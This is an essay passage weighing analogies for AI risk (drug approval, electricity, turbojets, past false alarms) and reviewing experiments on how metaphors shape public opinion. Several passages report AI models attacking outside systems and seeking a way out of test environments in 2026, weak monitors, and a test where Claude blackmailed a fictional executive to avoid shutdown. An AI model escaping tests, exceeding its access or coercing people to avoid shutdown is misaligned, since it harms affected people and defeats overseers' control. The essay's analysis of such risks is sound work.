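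Drug trials also don't show how to test something that might kill everyone. They put a limited number of volunteers at risk to protect everybody else, and doctors can stop them when the first patients fall ill. A review just before an AI's release might come too late, since the breakouts happened during the companies' own tests. Drug law is a better guide here than food law because it requires permission before the first human trial.

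Approval does even less to prevent misuse. The airliners that terrorists flew into buildings in September 2001 were airworthy. OxyContin, which the FDA approved in 1995, relieved pain but also helped start an epidemic of addiction. Patients at least need a doctor's prescription for OxyContin, whereas anyone can open an account with an AI company. A licence for a frontier model would therefore have to require continued monitoring of how people use it, and a regulator could hardly impose that condition on a model whose weights were public.

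## Checking the reassuring comparisons: electricity and past false alarms

People who compare AI to electricity expect AI's dangers to be real but manageable with ordinary rules, written as people learn. In the 1880s a company could sell electric lighting without proving to any regulator that it was safe. The wires killed people, but cities, insurers and engineers made them safer as they spread. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died among the wires above a Manhattan street while a lunchtime crowd watched, and the city soon began to cut down dangerous overhead lines.

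### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still have large effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They think superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea, whereas Bostrom accepts that it could kill everyone and argues that the potential benefits may justify the risk.

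They divide the path from the laboratory to society into four stages:

1. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model.
2. Companies build products that use it.
3. People learn to use the products.
4. Organisations and laws change to take full advantage of them.

Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster research does little to speed up the later ones. Electricity fits this pattern. Central power stations opened in 1882, but around 1900 electric motors still drove only about 5% of American factory machinery. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, after factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor.

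For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan reports a similar pattern in software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and deliver software only moderately faster.

Forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid takeover, also give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call his 2021 technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong.

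They favour resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. In a 2026 essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation depends on controlling access at a single point, but freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Resilience spreads defences across many points. For example, laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, whether or not a customer used AI to design the sequence.

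Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is software that searches other software for flaws. Such programs have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. But defenders adopted them too, and had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was less secure, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that AI could shift the balance between attackers and defenders again.

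### Dangers that do not wait for customers

The journalist Derek Thompson calls the original essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI and accepts its account of jobs, but doubts its reassurance about risk. The essay could be right about jobs even if it is wrong about risk. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker need not wait for organisations that are slow to adopt AI, so their case on misuse has to rest on the strength of defences.

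In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project makes the broader objection that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to cautious institutions, such as hospitals let down by a tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Hospitals were slow to buy prediction tools, but in one study 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The adopters who matter most for catastrophic risk are AI labs, governments and armed forces, and the labs can use a new model as soon as they have trained it.

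The breakouts of summer 2026 support this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks arise when companies deploy AI, rather than when they develop it, but the OpenAI and Anthropic models attacked outside systems during the companies' own tests. A defender can reply that connecting an AI agent to the internet already counts as deployment. The claim then holds, but it is much less reassuring, because a company can deploy AI this way without waiting for slow-moving customers to adopt it.

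Slow institutions are also a problem for resilience. To show how slowly organisations adopt technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century. But the governments that run such systems would also have to protect hospitals, power grids and schools from AI attacks, and they acknowledge that the American government has done little of this so far. If institutions are as slow to defend against AI as they are to adopt it, the delay does not help the people who depend on them.

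Their position on self-improving AI has also changed. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the machine. Ten months later Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He went further in the September note, where he wrote that "full" self-improvement, with no human involvement, could end people's control. He now considers it a better target for regulation than computing power. He still doubts that it would produce superintelligence, and he welcomed a statement from OpenAI that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and should wait until it is safe.

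This is a substantial concession to people who fear an accident. The electricity comparison still holds for AI that needs human help at many steps, but what happens once AI no longer needs that help remains open. *AI is not normal technology* points out that gradual effects at first do not show that a technology belongs in the same category as earlier ones.

### Jet engines and overpopulation on Mars

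Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has for years used a different comparison, to the turbojet. In 2023 he told the BBC, as TechSpot reported, that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* includes a slide with the date 1920 instead and a prediction that AI will become safe through "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did.

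LeCun is right that nobody could have written the safety manual for turbojets in 1930, although the English engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on one that January. The first jet airliner, the Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air within three months in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until it split, which showed that the cabins had failed from metal fatigue. Later designers used these findings.

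LeCun told Time, in an interview titled *Yann LeCun*, that making airliners very safe took decades of careful engineering. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had also died in the process. Aviation could learn this way because each crash left wreckage to study and people to study it. If AI needed 100 serious failures to become as safe, and humanity had a 1% chance of not recovering from each one, the chance of getting through all 100 would be 37%.

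LeCun would reject the 1%. His current view is in the title of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. According to the Korean news site iNews24, he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that AI built to proper safety standards would be safer than making jets. He added that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful AI could suddenly appear and rule humanity, and that present systems are not clever enough to control people.

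His argument therefore depends on small failures happening before large ones. The 2026 breakouts partly support it, since they were small and Anthropic learned from them that its monitors needed improvement. But they don't show that the next failure will also be small. If models improve quickly between failures, the lessons from one may not apply to the next.

In 2015, Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher and then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell later answered that AI research was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without asking what people would breathe there. Russell's comparison fits better because it describes a deliberate project, and companies are spending heavily to build AGI.

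Ng was also claiming that the danger was far off, which was reasonable in 2015, when no AI could write a decent page of prose. That claim is much less convincing now that AI writes most of the code at many software companies. Ng gave another reason for calm in late 2023, when he described giving GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, then asking it to cut carbon emissions while reminding it that humans cause them. Over many attempts, the model never called the function and instead proposed measures such as a publicity campaign. This was a fair test of whether a crude prompt could lead a chatbot of the time to choose an obviously catastrophic action, but a much more capable agent pursuing a long task might fail in ways that such a test would miss.

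### Fifty technologies without a catastrophe

A more general reassurance is that people have invented a great many things and are still here. Suppose someone lists 50 technologies comparable to AI and finds that none caused a catastrophe. If each carried the same independent risk p, the chance of such a clean record would be:

(1 − p)⁵⁰

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the record cannot rule out a risk of about 5.8% per technology. The rule of three, the 3/n shortcut that Lipsitch and Inglesby used against Fouchier, gives 6%. Getting the limit below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 comparable technologies, more than anyone has to count.

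The calculation assumes that a catastrophe would have shown up in the list, but extinction could not, because nobody would be left to make the list. Humanity would survive 50 technologies about 5% of the time if each carried a 6% risk of extinction, and about 95% of the time if each carried a 0.1% risk. Ordinarily, a record with no extinctions would favour the lower risk by about 21 to one. But anyone who compiles the list is certain to find such a record, whichever risk is correct. If the comparison should take that certainty into account, the record favours neither risk and sets no limit on the risk of extinction.

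Some philosophers disagree. In a story made famous by John Leslie, 50 marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but may still sensibly suspect that they meant to miss. On this view, humanity's survival is evidence that its inventions were fairly safe. The dispute affects only extinction, because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it. The clean record is therefore better evidence against disasters of that size. But whether the record is clean depends on what counts as a disaster. Machine-made cigarettes were a new technology in the 1880s, and smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century.

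The choice of reference class changes the answer even more, as with Bostrom's urn. The count of 24 below comes from a list of general-purpose technologies by the economist Richard Lipsey and two colleagues, and the other counts are illustrative. None of the limits are adjusted for the problem of missing observers.

| Reference class | Cases without extinction | 95% upper limit on the risk |
|---|---|---|
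| Major inventions of every kind | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Technologies comparable to AI | 50 | 5.8% |
| General-purpose technologies, such as steam power | 24 | 11.7% |
| Technologies that some scientists feared could end humanity, such as nuclear weapons | 3 | 63% |
| Machines that surpass people at nearly all cognitive work | 0 | 100% |

Someone who instead chose the arrival of a more capable species as the reference class would think of the Neanderthals, who died out after modern humans reached Europe. Counting past cases can't show which class is right, because that depends on whether AI has the features that made earlier inventions safe, which is the question the count was supposed to answer.

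Defenders of continued development can reasonably reply that an upper limit is not an estimate, and that the same arithmetic would allow a 6% risk of catastrophe from a new kind of battery. Nobody worries about that, because engineers understand how batteries fail. The important questions are whether the technology could plausibly cause a catastrophe and whether people can watch it and correct it as it spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI risk has no useful reference class. This is consistent with their comparison of AI to electricity, because they use it to explain how technologies spread, not to calculate a probability.

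The reply addresses the right question but doesn't settle it, because AI developers know much less about how their product fails than battery engineers know about theirs. Years of safe use are reassuring only if the models used were capable enough to pursue an unwanted aim and resist correction.

### Counting the alarms instead

Another argument is based on past warnings rather than past technologies, as with Trump's list of supposed hoaxes. Some warnings have been false alarms. In 1910, newspapers reported that the tail of Halley's Comet contained a poisonous gas, and some people bought pills to protect themselves. The Earth passed by unharmed.

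False alarms are rarer than people suppose, however. In a 2013 study for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and found only four in which a government had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. Many of the others were real dangers or were still in dispute, and in some no government had acted. A warning can also look false because people heeded it. Computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000 partly because programmers had spent years fixing date errors in software.

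The AI Futures Project prefers the example of Covid-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated the growth in cases, while the other noted that the world seldom changes quickly and expected the worst to be avoided. The second approach usually gives better forecasts, but it failed badly with Covid-19. The AI Futures Project admits that it could be accused of choosing a favourable case and ignoring the false alarm over Halley's Comet. It argues that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger were absent. *Dark Speculation* (2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem", and recommends working out detailed scenarios of disasters that have not happened yet.

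Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when more research could show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. They put a runaway AI in this class, but they do not claim that the uncertainty means safety, and they want governments to make reducing it a priority.

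That is sensible advice, but the asteroid is a poor argument for relaxing. Astronomers issued a formal warning once the chance of impact passed 1%, and they pointed powerful telescopes at the asteroid. Observing it also could not bring it closer, whereas the most direct way to learn what a more capable AI will do is to build one.

### Whether talk of doom serves the companies

Some critics object less to the estimated odds of catastrophe than to the people discussing them. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) notes that the industry's leaders called for a slowdown just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She argues that, whatever the leaders believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing the harms AI already does. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that such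 talk makes the same executives look like the only people who can keep everyone safe.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) begin *AI and the falling sky* with a Buddhist tale about a hare that feels a fruit fall on its head, concludes that the Earth is ending and starts a stampede. They object that companies with money at stake are leading the debate on AI ethics, and that fear of extinction draws attention from unfair treatment of people now. For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support. They think such claims hinder regulation of present harms. But they left out preprints, books and company reports, where much of the technical argument appears, so their finding applies mainly to the journal literature and is weaker evidence about the danger itself.

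Samrat X and Sharma (2026) write in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the bosses may be trying to fool everyone and AI may still kill everyone. A conflict of interest is a reason to give an executive's word less weight, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from tests and incidents. Some of the people giving warnings also have no company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google before he began speaking out, and he told the BBC that a 10% risk seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody knew how to make a sensible one. People who offer reassurance can have financial interests too. LeCun runs his own AI company, and Jensen Huang sells the chips.

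The claim about distraction is partly factual, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in 2025. In three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. A poll from the week of Coxon's resignation fits this result. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 64% thought advanced AI likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80% expected extensive job losses within ten years, though critics have accused the pollster of asking leading questions. Neither the experiments nor the poll measured how lawmakers spend their time, which is more limited than people's capacity to worry, so a legislature that holds hearings on superintelligence may still postpone a bill on data centres.

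Some critics want AI companies to take their own comparisons more seriously. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of comparing AI's danger to that of nuclear technology while discarding the safety thresholds of the nuclear age. Jecker and colleagues also want existential risk to stay on the agenda, alongside other problems. Their complaint is a good reason to distrust rules that only the leading companies could meet, but not to oppose incident reports or outside inspection, which would help with both present and future harms.

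### Systems that act on their own

Electricity is the best of these comparisons for thinking about benefits. It shows that a technology can be dangerous and still improve nearly every part of life, and that most of the work of making it useful and safe happens outside the laboratory. The comparison also fits concerns about misuse, since electricity does harm when people build badly with it or use it against one another. Franzen takes this view of AI and fears people who would use it for destructive missions far more than the machine itself. He also argues that any AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. That doesn't follow, because intelligence helps a system achieve its aims without determining what they are.

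The comparison works badly for accidents with a system that acts on its own. A fuse protects a house because the current doesn't try to get around it, whereas OpenAI's models looked for a way out of their test environment. Electrical faults and jet crashes also stay local, so their history is no guide to a failure that kills everyone or leaves people unable to switch the system off.

Reassurance about AI's speed is also separate from reassurance about where it is heading. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) points out that each claim in the case for imminent superintelligence combines a direction with a pace. The slow spread of electricity is evidence about pace. If AI also spreads slowly, people would have more years to improve the odds, but they would still have to use that time to do so.

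## Measuring what analogies do to an audience

A comparison can fail as an argument and still persuade people. Maas's five stages of influence on policy all assume that metaphors can change how people think. The best-known evidence for this assumption comes from experiments about crime, but later experiments have cast doubt on those results.

### Beasts and viruses

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Of those who read about a beast, 74% favoured enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest of the virus group preferred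 social reforms such as better schools.

The gap of 18 percentage points is what we would expect if the metaphor had changed the answers of nearly one in five readers. But only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most named the statistics.

In a second experiment the two versions differed by a single word, and the gap was still 17 points. In a third, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word. This made no difference, so having the word in mind was not enough. The last two experiments asked people to choose what to investigate first from schools, the economy, the police and prisons. The metaphor affected their choice when it came in the first sentence of the report, but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by guiding how people interpret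 what they read next. If that is right, a speaker who opens with the Russian roulette analogy should influence an audience more than one who ends with it.

Two years later, in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same researchers reported that the metaphors swayed even people who could not remember them. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers then ran four follow-up experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a version that simply called crime a "problem". In some versions, they also removed other figures of speech that might have reinforced the beast or the virus, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". The metaphor had no effect in any of the experiments, the first with 253 Dutch people and the others with 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans.

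The table gives the share of people who favoured enforcement, or who chose to investigate the police or prisons. The last row comes from the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues, and the others from the 2011 experiments.

| Experiment | Beast | Virus | "Problem" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor repeated in the report | 74% | 56% | Not tested |
| One word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% | Not tested |
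| Synonym task, no metaphor in the report | 64% | 65% | Not tested |
| What to investigate, metaphor first | 40% | 22% | Not tested |
| What to investigate, metaphor last | 31% | 36% | Not tested |
| First choice from five measures, 2014 | 53% | 55% | 56% |

The 2014 experiment had more than 300 readers for each version, so it would almost certainly have detected a 17-point gap. But its participants ranked five measures, as in the 2013 study, whereas the students in the 2011 study had to think of their own. The 2014 experiment therefore does not directly refute the first result.

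People favored enforcement more after reading about crime, whatever the wording. Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0, if their top two measures were both reforms, to 2, if both were enforcement. After reading, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. Without the neutral version, researchers could easily have credited the beast metaphor with a change that any report on crime would have caused.

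Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated their experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) and found that opinion on crime had shifted since the first studies, but that the metaphors still had an influence. The dispute remains open, and metaphors in general probably have smaller effects than those reported in 2011. Writers on AI often leave out these caveats. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites the crime experiments as evidence that metaphors can change behaviour without people noticing.

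### One sentence about AI

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested short messages about AI on a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. One group read that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both messages and a fourth read neither. All four groups then said how much they supported developing AI, funding it publicly or banning it.

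On a scale from 0 to 4, average support was 2.59 after the hopeful message, 2.41 after the warning, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the hopeful message and the warning was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who read the hopeful message would be more supportive about 55% of the time.

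Bingaman and colleagues call the warning a "Pandora's box" frame, but the participants never saw that phrase. The message states some dangers without comparing AI to anything, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of analogies.

The pictures in the same experiment were closer to an analogy. Some participants saw a Terminator robot, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the villain of a Marvel film. Others saw virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa, friendly robots or no picture. The pictures made no difference by themselves, but they affected how people responded to the messages. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants with the hopeful message. A comparison with *Terminator* may therefore strengthen a warning without persuading anyone on its own. The evidence is thin, because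 these are the two most extreme of 16 groups, each with only about 120 people.

### Humanlike wording and warning articles

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested much longer texts in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave 815 Americans without a background in computer science seven or eight pages to read, and questioned them before and after. Four of the five reading packets were neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. Each topic had two versions, one with humanlike wording, such as a model that "thinks", and one that described the same system as a tool. The fifth packet, which 97 people read, contained excerpts from three articles warning about AI.

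Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the data are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. When they combined the answers for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of humanlike wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The warning articles had a clear effect on two measures. After reading them, people took a less positive view of AI's impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing.

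The table shows the average change on three of the measures, each on a five-point scale.

| Packet | AI's impact on society is positive | Testing can make AI safe | Humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, humanlike wording | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain wording | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, humanlike wording | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
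| Recommendation systems, plain wording | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Warning articles | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The Bayes factor for the change in views of AI's impact on society was 147,324, which makes it nearly certain that opinions changed but doesn't show by how much. The average fell from 2.25 to 1.85, a tenth of the scale's length. The Bayes factor for safety testing was 37.

These factors compare the same people before and after reading, the design that could have misled researchers in the crime experiments. The other four packets provide a rough check. Their readers became slightly more positive about AI's impact on society, by 0.10 on average, so the warning articles lowered opinion by about half a point compared with neutral reading.

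The check matters even more for the question about losing control. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among people who had just read warnings about rogue AI. Compared with the other groups, they ended up about 0.4 points more worried. Their own scores before and after reading make them look slightly less worried, but the statements they judged afterwards were more extreme than the earlier ones. One was that humans might be unable to turn advanced AI off. Hou and colleagues did not compare the groups in this way, and they classed the result for control as inconclusive.

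Some of the warnings relied on analogies. One article suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, and retold how a Soviet officer prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo in 1962. Another reported that Geoffrey Hinton used to justify his work by paraphrasing Oppenheimer. But the articles also described tests in which Claude blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, and reported that Hinton had left Google to speak freely. The half-point change could have come from the nuclear comparison, the experiments, Hinton's reputation or all three.

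### Which warnings people rank highest

A message can worry people without getting them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

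Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. People aged 18 to 24 were a little more receptive to them and ranked them fourth.

This method only ranks messages against each other. A respondent can rank the extinction message last and still find it persuasive. Nobody checked whether the respondents later signed anything. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been average.

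The authors work in advocacy and want to mobilise the public. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to hope to find that warnings about it fail. But their earlier survey had already pointed them towards jobs and children, and they use the result to support campaigning on everyday harms first.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers outside their own experience. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations for messages about AI. If the third is correct, analogies would be useful, because few people can picture a superintelligence but most can picture a revolver, or Häggström's taxi with their family inside. But the first explanation implies that people might avoid both of those images, because they are reminders of death.

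The ranking of messages is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which headlines about catastrophe did not displace concern about present harms, and people remained more concerned about those harms than about catastrophe. A warning about extinction can make people worry more about it while they still care more about jobs and children. Campaigners who fear extinction therefore have reason to doubt that they must choose between talking about extinction and talking about present harms.

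### The metaphors people choose for themselves

Most people use different comparisons for AI from those in expert debates. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected 11,790 usable answers. The most common were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%, and an assistant and a robot at 8% each. A genie accounted for 4%, a god for 1% and a thief for 0.5%. Gambles, weapons and pathogens were not among the 20 most common types.

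The wording of the question partly explains this. Asking how AI works invites people to describe the system, whereas the roulette and surgery analogies describe the decision to build it. Asking what it is like for companies to develop AI might have produced very different answers.

Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34%, as more people compared it to a teacher, a friend or an assistant and fewer to a computer or a search engine. The metaphors also became 41% warmer, according to an automatic measure of their language. So speakers who compare AI development to Russian roulette are addressing an audience that increasingly describes AI as a helpful companion.

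The metaphors people choose for AI also help predict how much they trust it. Age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date of the survey explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors, along with how human, warm and competent they made AI sound, raised this to 21%. But because this was a survey, calling AI a thief might make people distrust it, or people who already distrust it might choose that word.

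### A test for roulette and surgery

None of these experiments isolates a single comparison such as roulette or surgery. They also measured opinions within minutes of reading, so nobody knows whether the effects would last a week or grow with repetition. Most of the participants were American, and all were ordinary members of the public. Some of the people it matters most to persuade are legislators, judges and engineers, who may know enough to resist a bad analogy.

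Small effects are also hard to detect. If Coxon's posts changed the minds of 1% of the 100 million people they reached, that would be a million people. But an experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect a rise in support for a policy from 50% to 51%. The existing studies can rule out large effects on their participants, but not smaller ones that would matter in an election.

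A better experiment would give everyone the same paragraph about superintelligence, with a stated chance that it kills everyone and a stated hope that it cures most diseases. Five groups would then read different endings:

1. Nothing more.
2. Building it is like playing Russian roulette.
3. Building it is like having risky surgery.
4. People would gain little by taking this risk, and they can safely refuse it.
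5. If nobody takes this risk, people will go on dying of diseases it could have cured.

The fourth ending states the main point of the roulette analogy in plain words, and the fifth does the same for surgery. Participants would then give the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept, and choose between banning, delaying, licensing and freely allowing the work. If roulette lowered the acceptable risk no more than the fourth ending did, the analogy would only be a short way of making the argument. If roulette lowered it further, the image would have an effect beyond that of the plain statement, which might come from fear or from a better grasp of the argument. To help tell these apart, the researchers should also ask participants what they think happens if nobody builds the technology.

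Half of each group should read that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and the other half that it is one in six. If readers of the roulette ending were equally opposed in both cases, the comparison would have made them ignore the stated odds.

The experiment would need about 540 people in each group, or 2,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found. Detecting an equally small change in how people respond to the odds would take about four times as many. The researchers should question everyone again a month later and repeat the experiment outside the United States. They should also add a group that reads both comparisons, because people who follow the public debate will probably hear a reply to whichever comparison they hear first.
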